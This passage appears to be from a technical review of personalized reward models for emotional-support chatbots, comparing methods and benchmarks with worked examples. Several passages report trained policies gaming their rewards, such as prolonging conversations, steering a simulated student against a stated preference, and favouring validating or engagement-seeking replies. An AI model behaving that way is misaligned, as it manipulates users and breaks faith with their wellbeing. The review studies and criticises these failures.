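Simulated users rarely change in this way. Those in *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for support chatbots that can use tools, keep one style of emotional regulation for the whole dialogue. A chatbot could do well with such users by identifying their type early and sticking to it, but PAIR's real users complained about this behavior.

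If Ines picks the listening reply 80% of the time, a profile recording that preference still gives a good first guess. But the guess is wrong one time in five, and those may be the evenings when she has decided to do something about the quarrel. Quan and colleagues recommend that a current request override earlier preferences, and that a chatbot check that the user is ready before it gives advice.

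### Asking instead of guessing

A clarifying question costs a turn and may annoy someone who is upset. It is worth asking when

(chance that the best guess is wrong) × (cost of a wrong reply) > (cost of asking)

If unwanted advice is five times as bad as a question, the chatbot should ask whenever the chance that advice is unwanted is above 20%. Ines's profile alone puts her at that threshold, so any sign that tonight is different justifies a question. Unneeded sympathy is also less harmful than unwanted advice. If Tom gets a sympathetic sentence he didn't need, he can still ask for advice, but Ines may stop talking after a list of steps.

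Some users say what kind of support they want, so the chatbot doesn't need to ask. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, includes a user whose coworker took credit for an idea and who says they want to vent and don't want advice. The benchmark counts a reply as a failure if it sympathizes and then suggests talking to the manager. But a chatbot can respect a wish to vent without agreeing with everything the user says. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes venting from seeking advice and warns that language models may respond to the cues in either with agreement, whereas clinically informed support could also offer another interpretation or gentle pushback.

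High ratings after a clarifying question are weak evidence that the reply fitted the user. Fourteen of PAIR's 19 users said that its follow-up questions helped it to interpret them accurately, but users' ratings of how well it understood them were almost unrelated to how accurately it estimated their emotions. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of general assistants, found that people who answer clarifying questions can feel better understood and accept an answer more readily even when it still has problems.

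Asking users what support they want also reveals only their preference, which may not be what helps them. One PAIR user described its replies as "validating what I really wanted to hear" and later had doubts about the behaviour those replies had endorsed. If PAIR had asked beforehand what kind of support this person wanted, they might well have asked for validation. On some evenings PAIR instead asked people whether they had tried an earlier suggestion. Of 44 answers, 24 reported trying it with a good result and eight reported not trying it. These are self-reports from people who knew that researchers were watching, but they describe what people did after the conversation.

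## Learning a reward function for one user

A system can also learn a person's preferences from the replies they pick, without asking about them. Researchers have developed methods for this mostly on general tasks such as answering questions, and the experiments were not about people in distress. The experiments test whether a system can learn what an individual prefers and produce more replies of that kind.

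### Why one averaged reward fails

Suppose half of all users choose a listening reply over advice 80% of the time, and the other half do so 30% of the time. Overall, users choose listening 55% of the time, so a shared reward model would slightly favour listening replies for everyone.

If every person chose listening 55% of the time, the pooled data would be the same. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for randomness in people's choices, so a model fitted to the pooled data represents disagreement between groups as indecision within each person. To tell these situations apart, developers need several choices traceable to the same person, and ESConv has few of those.

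*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the failure with simulated users who wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze. The policy trained on their averaged reward settled on a wrong goal and served none of them well. In emotional support, the equivalent might be two sentences of sympathy followed by a short list of steps, which Ines finds pushy and Tom finds padded.

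A personalized reward model instead computes r(x, y, z), where x is the conversation so far, y is a reply and z is the user representation. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same but uses these scores instead of the shared ones. The listening reply scores 1.39 higher than the advice for a user who wants to be listened to, and 0.85 lower for a user who wants advice. The methods below differ mainly in what z is and how the system obtains it.

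### Inferring a user's type from a few choices

If the types are known in advance, Bayes' rule is enough. Ines is new, so the probability that she is a listener starts at one half. She then picks the listening reply three times. A listener would do that with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and an advice seeker with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The equal starting probabilities cancel, so the probability that she is a listener is now 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027), or about 0.95.

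| Choices so far | Probability that she is a listener | Predicted chance that she picks listening next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Listening | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Listening, listening | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Listening, listening, listening | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Listening, listening, advice | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Three choices are enough for a confident guess here because there are only two types and they differ a good deal. The prediction in the last column can't go above 0.8, however many choices she makes, because even someone who is certainly a listener picks advice one time in five.

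The calculation is the same whether listening helps Ines or keeps her dwelling on the quarrel. Its only ingredients are her three choices and the rates at which each type makes such choices, so a more accurate method of inference would only make the system surer of what she picks. (Whether people's picks track what relieves them is a separate empirical question.)

### A learned vector for each user

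Real users don't come with labels such as "listener", so Poddar and colleagues set out to learn the differences from the data. In their method, *variational preference learning* or VPL, z is a list of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. A neural network called an encoder takes in several of a user's choices and puts out a probability distribution over z, with a mean and a variance for each number. The reward model receives a z drawn from that distribution, together with the conversation and a reply. Engineers train the two networks together to maximize

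log P(the user's choices | z) − β × KL(distribution inferred for this user ‖ default distribution)

averaged over draws of z. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the distance between what the encoder inferred about this user and a default that is the same for everybody, and β sets the price of that distance. Training therefore keeps a fact about Ines in z only if it improves the predictions enough to cover its price.

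For the language experiments, Poddar and colleagues constructed users from a dataset that scores each reply on several qualities. One "user" prefers the more helpful reply and another the more honest one, and pairs on which they agreed were dropped. With the small language model GPT-2, an ordinary reward model predicted the users' choices with 49.8% accuracy, which is chance, and VPL with 74.8%. With four such users, the ordinary model reached 53.5% and VPL 61.5%. In a simpler test about favourite pets, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time overall but only 63.3% of the time on pairs that divided the users, so high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy where users disagree.

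VPL needs only a few choices from a new user, which Poddar and colleagues compare to a survey of two to eight questions. The system can also use the variances to measure its remaining uncertainty about the user and pick the questions that would reduce it most. Asking a user to choose between two replies doesn't help if people who want a listener and people who want advice would choose the same one. In the simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

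Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can end up not using z, a failure called *posterior collapse*. The conversation and the reply allow fairly good predictions without z, and the encoder can bring the KL penalty to zero by outputting the default distribution for every user. VPL then works as an ordinary shared reward model. On data with four constructed types of user, VPL collapsed at every value of β that Kim and Kim tried, and in their main comparison its accuracy was 57.0%, against 57.1% for a shared model.

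To fix the collapse, Kim and Kim paired each user with an invented one who made the opposite choice every time. Ines's counterpart, for example, picked the advice three times. If the encoder outputs the same distribution for both, that distribution can't reflect what Ines prefers. In training runs that had not collapsed, Kim and Kim noticed that the means for such a pair were equal in size but opposite in sign, while the variances were the same. They added a penalty that pushes the encoder toward this pattern. They also allowed more complicated distributions of z and let z's influence on the reward grow or shrink with the strength of the signal. The collapse disappeared, and accuracy on the four-type data rose from 57.0% to 61.6% with one language model and from 57.1% to 62.2% with a larger one.

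With two types, the repair added only about one percentage point. Even where VPL hadn't collapsed, it barely beat a shared model, at 62.4% against 62.3%. Poddar and colleagues had reported a much larger gain with two types, probably because the two teams prepared their data differently. A shared model couldn't reach 62% if two equally common types disagreed about every pair. A "personalized" reward model may treat everybody nearly alike, so finding no harm from one in an experiment would be weak evidence about personalization unless someone had checked that z affected its output.

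### Mixtures of shared parts

One can also build each person's reward from a few parts that all users share. *PAL*, a framework for learning varied preferences, represents a user as a blend of prototype users. If Ines were 70% listener and 30% advice seeker, her reward difference would be 0.7 × 1.39 − 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.72, and she would choose listening about 67% of the time. These weights describe her mixed tastes, not a 70% probability that she is purely a listener, so more data won't turn her into a pure type.

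Other methods, called low-rank, use shared features of replies and give each user a weight for each feature:

r(x, y, user) = weight₁ × feature₁(x, y) + weight₂ × feature₂(x, y) + …

A listening reply might score 0.9 for comfort and 0.1 for practicality, and an advice reply 0.2 and 0.8. The listening reply's total is then 1.4 higher than the advice reply's for Ines, who weights comfort at 2 and practicality at 0, and 1.4 lower for Tom, whose weights are reversed. The system learns the features once, from all users, so it has only a few weights to estimate for each new user. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that *PReF*, one such method, needs about ten choices from a new user.

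The features must also be learned from users' choices, which may not contain enough information. If everyone in the data cared equally about comfort and practicality, their choices would reveal only the sum of the two features, and the system could not learn to tell them apart. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) formalizes this in a theorem about *regret*, the difference in reward between the best reply for a user and the reply the system ranks first, added up over all interactions. If the users' weights together cover every direction in the space of features that could change which reply is best, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate keeps its total regret below a fixed limit, no matter how long it runs. Otherwise, for every learner in a broad class, total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

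The theorem assumes that choices follow a Bradley–Terry-type formula and that each user's best reply has a clearly higher reward than the next best. It defines the best reply by the reward function that generates the user's own choices. Every night Ines came back, a system with zero regret would give her the reply she was most inclined to pick.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, by Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), examines whether people can make sense of such shared parts. It studies reward models that combine several small scorers, called experts, with a router that weights them according to the conversation. After ordinary training, the experts behaved much alike. Wang and colleagues added penalties that made the router rely on few experts at a time and reduced the correlation between the experts' scores. When they then adjusted the router to individual preferences with 50 examples,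 accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the ordinary version. In a separate test, the penalties lowered overall accuracy by two to three points. If the experts had recognizable roles, a developer could also see what had changed for a given user, for instance that an expert in consoling replies now had most of the weight.

### Criteria written out for each user

*Generative reward models* are easier to read than a vector or a set of weights because they are language models that write out an evaluation before giving a score. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that writes a new evaluation for each user and situation. It takes in the current message, a sample of the user's earlier choices and any preferences the user has stated. It writes a description of the user, a list of weighted criteria and a score for each candidate reply. For Ines, it might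 write that a reply should acknowledge her hurt (50%), ask about her feelings (30%) and avoid instructions (20%). Because the criteria depend on the current message, the same person can get brief answers while driving and expressive ones in a casual chat. Researchers have also built reward models for personalized emotional support, such as PereGRM.

Training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations written by a stronger language model, after the researchers have filtered them. It then practises with reinforcement learning, where the reward for one evaluation is

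0.5 × (coverage of the user's stated preferences, from 0 to 1) + 1 × (1 if the reply the user chose gets the higher score, otherwise 0)

An LLM judge estimates coverage. An evaluation that covers 60% of Ines's stated preferences and ranks the two replies correctly gets a reward of 0.3 for coverage plus 1 for the ranking, or 1.3 in total. In the last stage, the model trains on increasingly difficult pairs of replies, and the reward no longer includes coverage.

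Because written evaluations vary, Zhang and colleagues have the model produce several and average the scores. To help with new users, they also sort users into 50 clusters by the descriptions the model wrote and add scores based on the preferences of similar users. Sixteen evaluations for the user and eight from similar users worked best. Using only scores from similar users did six to eight points worse than a single evaluation of the user's own preferences.

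Written criteria help with safety because a reviewer could notice and remove a line such as "agrees that the friend was in the wrong". But training favours whichever criteria predict the user's choices, and that line will improve the model's accuracy if the user tends to pick replies that take their side.

### From scores to different replies

One way to act on a user's scores is to train a single policy that takes z as an input. During training, the program samples many values of z and rewards each reply according to the z it was written for. When Ines arrives, the system infers her z from a few of her choices and gives it to the policy, which needs no further training.

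Poddar and colleagues found that training a policy on these scores works poorly if some users' scores are on a much larger scale than others'. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that reply to another one from the data, which lies between 0 and 1. Their policies controlled simulated robots, and their language experiments covered only reward models. Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM to train a language policy with 8 billion parameters and report that it surpassed models with about 70 billion.

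The other common way is *best-of-N* sampling. The policy writes several candidate replies, the reward model scores them for this user, and the system sends the one with the highest score. This method is easy to add to an existing chatbot, but it can only choose among the candidates. If none of them suggests that the friend may have spoken out of panic, Ines won't see that idea in the reply.

Both ways can exaggerate a preference. A policy trained for a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the original has, in the ideal case, the form

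new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(η × reward)

where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the original policy wrote listening replies and advice equally often. With Ines's reward difference of 1.39 and η = 1, it now writes listening replies 80% of the time, which matches her choices. With η = 3, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 4³ to 1, and she gets them more than 98% of the time. If all replies of one kind score alike, best-of-16 sends her advice only when all 16 candidates contain advice, which happens about once in 65,000 messages. A reward model that correctly predicts that Ines wants advice one time in five can therefore produce a chatbot that practically never gives her any, unless something in the conversation changes the scores.

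### How well the models predict individual preferences

Zhang and colleagues compared how well several methods predict real people's choices between chatbot replies. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and PRISM, a research collection of individual feedback. Earlier researchers had narrowed both to difficult cases in which personal taste matters. All the models in the table have 8 billion parameters, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

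| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared by all users | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Shared, plus a written persona (SynthesizeMe) | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaged with similar users' scores | 75.9% | 68.1% |

VPL and PAL are designed to model individual differences, but they did worse than a model that ignores those differences. On PRISM, P-GenRM using a single evaluation was only two points better than the shared model. These results fit Kang's remark that the evidence for personalization is mixed, and that ordinary baselines often match or beat personalized methods. People's inconsistency also limits how high a model can score. If everyone were like Ines and chose the expected reply 80% of the time, a perfect model would score 80%.

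*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoided that limit by constructing the right answers. It has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of points that user wants addressed. Someone who asks how to make friends in a new city might want the answer to allow for shyness and a small budget. For each question, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one reply that covers the points and another that avoids them. A reward model passes if it scores the first reply higher. Human raters gave the replies that covered the points 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the others about 1.5.

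The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. Ma and colleagues read this as a sign that current reward models struggle with personalization. However, the general-purpose models received only the question and the two replies, so the figure is best read as a measure of how well a model can guess a user's preference without any information about that user. The models beat chance because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, what one user wants overlaps with what makes an answer good for anyone. Human raters also scored the matching replies 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so the pairs differ somewhat in general quality. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the replies, which may have given it an advantage.

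Ma and colleagues then added ten relevant earlier posts from the user's history. Accuracy fell, since ordinary reward models aren't trained to use such material. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of points the user would probably want addressed, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any history. With a list of what the user actually wanted addressed, accuracy was nearly perfect. Reward models can evidently apply a person's criteria once they have them, and the main difficulty is inferring those criteria from past behaviour.

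A reward model's good score on a benchmark doesn't guarantee good replies. To test how well their benchmark predicts reply quality, Ma and colleagues used six ordinary reward models to pick the best of 16 replies and to train a small policy, and had an LLM judge rate the results against each user's list. The models' benchmark rankings correlated with their rankings in these tests at 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. Both correlations are higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models they could easily arise by chance. They are too weak to support the claim in *Personalized RewardBench* that its accuracy is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

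### Rewards for learning about the user

These methods need past choices or a profile, and new users have neither. Wan and colleagues instead train a policy to learn about the user during the conversation. The system keeps a probability for each type of user and updates it after every answer, as in the example of Ines's three choices. The policy receives the usual reward for a good conversation, plus a "curiosity" reward after each turn equal to the rise in the probability of the user's true type. The trainer has to know the true type to calculate this reward, which is possible with simulated users.

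In Ines's case the probability rose from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, so the rewards for the three turns would be 0.23, 0.15 and 0.07. The total can never exceed 0.5, and the policy gains nothing by continuing once it has identified her type. Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding accuracy itself at every turn, measured as the probability minus 0.5. The same turns would then receive 0.23, 0.38 and 0.45, and every further turn would receive about 0.45 even if Ines revealed nothing new. Policies trained this way learned to prolong conversations, even though the reward did not include engagement.

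In the main experiment, a language model taught simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. An LLM judge rated the policy with the curiosity reward as better personalized than the ordinary one in 75% of comparisons, but preferred the ordinary policy's conversations for general quality in 60%. A variant that rewarded the rise in the logarithm of the probability did well on both, with 74% for personalization and 57.5% for quality. Each student had one fixed preference and would usually state it when asked, so the task was easier than finding out what someone like Ines wants tonight.

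Another variant rewarded the policy for being certain about the student's type, whether or not it was right. The policy then steered students toward one type. In one example, the student said they preferred stories, and the teacher insisted on hands-on activities anyway. A support chatbot with a reward like this could learn to ask Ines leading questions about her hurt until everything she wrote looked like it came from a listener. It would then be confident about her preference because of evidence it had helped produce.

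## Reward models built for personalized emotional support

A personalized reward model normally learns from a person's own choices. Researchers working on emotional support rarely have such records, because each seeker in ESConv left only about a dozen star ratings and most later datasets have no real seekers. They have instead used personas that a language model infers from old chats, groups of people who give similar ratings, annotators' labels, and the reactions of simulated users. The choice among these substitutes strongly affects what a chatbot learns from the reward.

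### Criteria written for each persona

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, present a dataset called PersonaEmp and a generative reward model called PereGRM. To build the dataset, they used a version of WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, that already included "memories" of each user (short notes on events and preferences). A language model inferred a persona from each user's notes, with instructions not to speculate beyond the evidence. Zheng and colleagues then had a language model write 5,463 messages that the 2,780 users might plausibly send.

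One persona in PersonaEmp is a shy person who has a few close friends and prefers books and music to sport. In a message written for this persona, the user feels bad about saying no to a cousin who keeps asking to meet up. PersonaEmp draws on real users' chat histories, but the distress in its messages is invented, and those users never saw or rated any replies.

PereGRM is an LLM judge that scores a reply on three dimensions.

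- *Resonation* is how well the reply captures the user's feelings and needs, given their past and personality.
- *Expression* is how well its strategy and tone suit that personality.
- *Reception* is how supportive this particular user would find it.

For each dimension, the judge takes in the message, the memories, the persona and the situation, and writes criteria for this one case. For Ines, a criterion under expression might be that the reply should ask before it suggests anything. The judge then gives a score from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The program combines the three scores with a harmonic mean and subtracts a penalty for poor general quality:

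reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception) − 0.5 × (1 − general quality)

General quality covers things like coherence and relevance, and its score doesn't depend on the user.

A harmonic mean stays low if any one score is low. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, it is about 0.54, whereas the ordinary average is 0.70. If general quality is 0.8, the penalty is 0.1 and the final reward is 0.44. The harmonic mean encourages balanced improvement, as Zheng and colleagues intended. Raising the 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.17, while raising one of the 0.9s to 1 adds only 0.01.

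The harmonic mean also means that a low reception score can nearly rule out a reply by itself. Suppose one reply to Ines points out that her friend may have spoken out of panic. The judge gives it 0.9 for resonation and expression but only 0.3 for reception, because it predicts that she won't welcome the idea. A blander, consoling reply gets 0.65 on all three. With an ordinary average, the first reply would score higher, at 0.70 to 0.65, but with the harmonic mean it scores lower, at 0.54 to 0.65.

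For reception, the judge is instructed to check whether the reply feels respectful and not intrusive, whether it meets the user's unspoken need, and whether it leaves this user "genuinely eager to continue the conversation". The unspoken need might be for autonomy or practical advice, so PereGRM doesn't simply reward comfort. The last check is harder to defend, because someone becoming dependent on a chatbot would be very eager to continue. The reward includes no measure of later wellbeing, and this dataset couldn't provide one because each example is a single message and a single reply.

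### How much of the improvement is personal

Zheng and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and tested it on users not in the training data. The table gives average scores on a 1-to-5 scale from two LLM judges, one of which also supplied the reward during training.

| Method | Judge used in training | Other judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 3.73 | 2.86 |
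| No training, summary of the user's memories in the prompt | 3.69 | 2.73 |
| No training, three relevant memories in the prompt | 3.63 | 2.80 |
| Trained with PERM, a similar reward without user information | 4.24 | 3.11 |
| Trained with RLPA, a general personalization method | 4.41 | 3.43 |
| Trained with PereGRM, one evaluation per reply | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| Trained with PereGRM, average of eight evaluations | 4.53 | 3.58 |

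Adding memories to the prompt without training made the scores slightly worse. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the hard part is working out from the memories what kind of support a person needs. This fits the finding in *Personalized RewardBench* that raw history lowered accuracy until a model turned it into a list of criteria.

Much of the gain from training has little to do with personalization. PERM uses no information about the user, yet it accounts for most of the improvement according to the judge used in training, and about a third according to the other. In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues held out everyone with one type of personality profile. PereGRM is meant to adapt to new people, but its advantage in this test was small. With one evaluation per reply, it scored 3.32 from the second judge, compared with 3.22 for PERM.

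They also removed the memories from the trained model's input. Its score in the harder test fell only from 4.34 to 4.20, still far above the untrained model's 3.64. But when they gave it another user's memories, the score dropped to 3.47. The trained model evidently uses its information about a person, and wrong information lowers its score more than correct information raises it. This is a reason to worry about old or mistaken profiles, such as those PAIR's users complained about.

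All of these scores come from language models. Zheng and colleagues report no human evaluation in the main text or appendix. Their second judge is a useful check, since a policy can learn to produce whatever the model that trains it scores highly. But it isn't fully independent, because both judges applied criteria that DeepSeek, the second judge, had written in advance. In EmoHarbor, even when a judge had access to a simulated user's inner state, its ratings of whether support had adapted to the user agreed only moderately with those of real people.

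The paper's own example of a good reply shows what such scores can miss. A user is upset because someone said their restaurant work doesn't count as experience. Their history suggests that they take pride in past achievements. The trained model's reply calls the frustration completely valid and lists the skills they learned, describing them as highly transferable. Such a user would probably like this reply. It includes no question about who made the remark, though, and it would be less useful if that person was a recruiter explaining what a job requires.

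A reward can also adapt to what the user seems to need in the moment. CARE, the method in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), produces a scoring rubric that weights three kinds of empathy according to that need. Cognitive empathy gets the most weight when someone is trying to make sense of a complicated conflict, affective empathy when they blame themselves, and proactive empathy when they want help with a practical problem. This is closer to what Quan and colleagues recommend for users whose goals shift. They also recommend that the system go back to listening when a user declines advice.

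After training on preferences, CARE gave more weight to affective empathy the more negative the user's emotion was, while proactive empathy remained a minor component. Policies trained with CARE nevertheless did more than comfort users. One shifted from paraphrasing and advice toward reappraisal, and another used more questions, reappraisal and information. A reward model's weights are therefore a poor guide to the behaviour it will produce.

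### Predicting a real seeker's rating

Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), at Kyoto University, trained a model to predict the star ratings that real seekers in ESConv gave their supporters (*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*). The model doesn't write supportive replies, but a developer could use its predictions as a reward for a chatbot that does. Fu and colleagues did not test this.

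GPT-4.1-mini first explained each rating in four steps: what the seeker wanted, which strategy the supporter used, whether the two matched, and why the seeker gave that number of stars. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, was then trained to write such an explanation and predict the rating. GPT-4.1-mini was given each rating beforehand, so its explanations were after-the-fact rationalizations. It identified the supporter's strategy correctly in 63% of training cases, and its judgment of the match was consistent with the rating in 74%.

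In one example from the paper, a seeker said they were doing "pretty good" and staying with family for the holidays. The supporter guessed that this must be stressful and got one star. GPT-4.1-mini attributed the low rating to the supporter's failure to address academic pressure, which the seeker hadn't mentioned in the exchange shown. The paper classes this explanation as unacceptable. A simpler explanation is that the seeker disliked being told they must be stressed.

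In the next stage, Fu and colleagues looked for groups of people with similar preferences. They made two copies of the model, one for a "majority" and one for a "minority", and repeated two steps.

- They assigned users to the copy with the lower *perplexity* on their dialogues. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text: if it gives every word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4.
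- They trained each copy further on the dialogues assigned to it.

This procedure treats each conversation as a separate user, and the program moves users between groups in batches. Someone who took part twice would count as two users and could end up in two different groups.

Finally, Fu and colleagues trained a single model with reinforcement learning. It gets +1 for predicting the exact number of stars and −1 otherwise, so predicting four stars for a five-star message is penalized as much as predicting one star. A further penalty keeps the model close to whichever copy suits the conversation. The model is rewarded only for accurately predicting ratings of how helpful a message seemed during the chat, and its training uses no measure of later wellbeing.

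Adding the groups and learning to write explanations each improved the model's predictions, but combining them worked less well than either alone. Fu and colleagues report macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognizing low ratings (one to three stars) and high ones. When the model learned only to predict the rating, adding the groups raised the score from 0.55 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.61. When it also learned to write explanations, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 0.61 and the version with groups 0.59. Fu and colleagues attribute the lower score to errors in GPT-4.1-mini's explanations. For low ratings alone, which a support chatbot most needs to recognize, their best score after reinforcement learning was 0.36, below the 0.40 that GPT-4.1-mini reached without additional training.

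### What the ESConv ratings show about groups

Fu and colleagues also reanalyzed the ratings by type of strategy. They counted reflection of feelings, self-disclosure and reassurance as emotion-oriented, and questions, restatements, suggestions and information as cognition-oriented. The table shows how many ratings for each type were four or five stars.

| Group | Emotion-oriented | Cognition-oriented |
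| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 1,826 of 1,946 (94%) | 3,020 of 3,322 (91%) |
| Minority | 192 of 432 (44%) | 264 of 806 (33%) |

Emotion-oriented strategies got high ratings more often than cognition-oriented ones in both groups. Fu and colleagues describe the effect as stronger in the minority, where the gap is eleven percentage points instead of three. But the majority gives high ratings to almost everything, which leaves little room for a gap. Comparing odds avoids this problem and shows nearly the same preference in both groups. The odds of a high rating are about 1.5 times as great for emotion-oriented strategies in the majority and about 1.6 times as great in the minority.

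For this analysis, a conversation belongs to the majority group if more than 60% of its ratings are four or five stars, as in 81.4% of conversations. The other 18.6% form the minority group. The groups therefore differ in how satisfied people were or how generously they rated, and the minority may include both strict raters and people who had a bad supporter. Adapting to this difference teaches a system which people tend to give lower ratings, but not what support they would prefer.

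The analysis doesn't show that people like Tom are rare, either. It groups questions and suggestions together, although he might value a suggestion and be impatient with a question. Timing may also explain part of the advantage of emotion-oriented strategies, since questions tend to come early.

### Rewarding correct reasoning

*COMPEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a chatbot partly for how it arrives at a reply. Before replying, the model has to analyze the conversation so far, then the seeker's emotional state, and then which strategy to use. Twenty trained annotators marked such steps as correct or incorrect and compared model-written replies with the original ones. A reward model trained on these labels gives +1 or −1 to each of the three steps and to the format. It also gives the reply +1 if it is at least as good as the reference and −1 if not, so the maximum total is 5.

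COMPEER then divides the reward by a factor that grows with the reply's similarity to the other candidates and to earlier messages, because training had made the model repetitive. For longer replies, the factor is close to

(1 + similarity to other candidates) × (1 + similarity to the conversation)

With similarities of 0.5 and 0.4, a reward of 5 falls to about 2.4. As written, the formula also shrinks negative totals, so a bad reply is penalized less if it is repetitive. It only discourages repeated wording within one conversation, so a chatbot could go over the same phone call with Ines every night in new words without a penalty.

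Although personality plays a part in COMPEER, its reward isn't personalized. Wang and colleagues used personality descriptions to rewrite training dialogues in more varied styles, which made the reward model somewhat more accurate. Nothing in the scoring depends on who receives the reply. The reward model also has trouble with the psychological judgments it is there to make: it caught 67% of the incorrect analyses of the conversation but only 36% of the incorrect analyses of the seeker's emotional state. (GPT-4o, without this training, caught 4% of those.)

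The reward does not include any measure of how the seeker feels, even within the conversation. Wang and colleagues measured this only for evaluation, using the SAGE benchmark, in which a simulated seeker's emotional score changes after every reply. The average final score was 14.2 for the base model and 48.9 for COMPEER. Another small model, InternLM3, reached 47.5 without this training when prompted to reason in the same three steps.

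### Rewarding the user's reaction

In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to defining good support in advance. They argue that a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry to hear that" can get the top empathy score on an expert's scale and still leave the user unmoved. A single score also hides why a reply failed, since giving advice too early and dismissing the user's feelings may score equally low. Finally, language models apply abstract scales inconsistently, and small changes in the prompt can change their scores. Ye and colleagues consider the user's next message a more direct and reliable sign of whether a reply worked.

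Their method, RAPO, works as follows.

- GPT-4o picks out the moments in ESConv conversations that are worth learning from, which reduces about 13,000 supporter turns to 5,412.
- At each of these moments, the chatbot writes four replies, and a model trained to play people in distress reacts to each one.
- An LLM judge, with instructions to take the position of a real user, compares the four replies and reactions. It ranks them, gives each a score between 0 and 1, and writes a critique.
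- Training makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
- The chatbot also learns from its worst reply. The program shows a copy of the model the reaction and the critique, and trains the chatbot toward the words this better-informed copy would have chosen.

Suppose the four scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the best reply gets a normalized score of +1.34 and the worst gets −1.34. Because each reply is scored only relative to the others, training reinforces the best of the four even if all four are poor.

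RAPO simulates a person's reaction to each reply and rewards the reply whose reaction the judge rates best. It comes closer than the other systems here to rewarding an effect on the user, but it considers only one message of reaction and not later wellbeing. The simulator's prompt also states that its reaction indicates whether the support was effective, a rule that real seekers don't follow.

On EmoHarbor, RAPO raised the average score of a small Qwen model from 2.10 to 2.27 on a scale from 1 to 5. To test whether the reactions mattered, Ye and colleagues replaced them with scores on a fixed expert scale and kept the rest of the method. The average fell to 2.18, which they take as support for their argument. The scores on separate dimensions support it less well, because nearly all of the difference came from human-likeness (2.90 with reactions, 2.46 without) and safety (4.42 and 4.01).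 The version with the expert scale scored slightly higher than RAPO on mood improvement (1.28 and 1.26) and on solving the problem (1.90 and 1.86). Using the user's reaction seems to have made the chatbot sound more natural without making its simulated users feel better.

Master's students also compared the two versions on 50 dialogues with simulated seekers. They preferred RAPO in 23 and the version with the expert scale in 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

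Ye and colleagues kept some fixed standards. The judge's instructions list faults that must lower the score, including escalating or reinforcing the user's negative emotions. This rule could discourage a chatbot from joining in when Ines criticizes her friend. It is less likely to catch co-rumination that looks like comfort, because the judge is given only one conversation and will treat a grateful reply as a good reaction.

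## What people rate highly and what relieves their distress

A person's ratings show what is good for them only if they can tell which reply helped and choose or rate on that basis. At two in the morning, Ines may know that another hour on the phone call will make her feel worse, and continue anyway. Or she may believe afterward that the hour helped when it didn't. Research on social media mostly concerns choices people make against their better judgment, while research on emotional support is more informative about people who misjudge what helped. In the experiments below, human participants read prepared messages or talked to friends. None of the experiments involved a chatbot or a reward model.

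### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that learns what to order by tracking what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to limit this by buying only a few small bags. Since the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders bigger ones. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

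They call a task an *inversion problem* when its goal involves a mental state that the data don't contain, so designers have to infer that state from behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long sound takes to return, but converting those times into distances requires physics, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Recording more echoes doesn't remove the need for the physics. Similarly, more ratings from Ines wouldn't show whether the replies she rates highly are the ones that relieve her.

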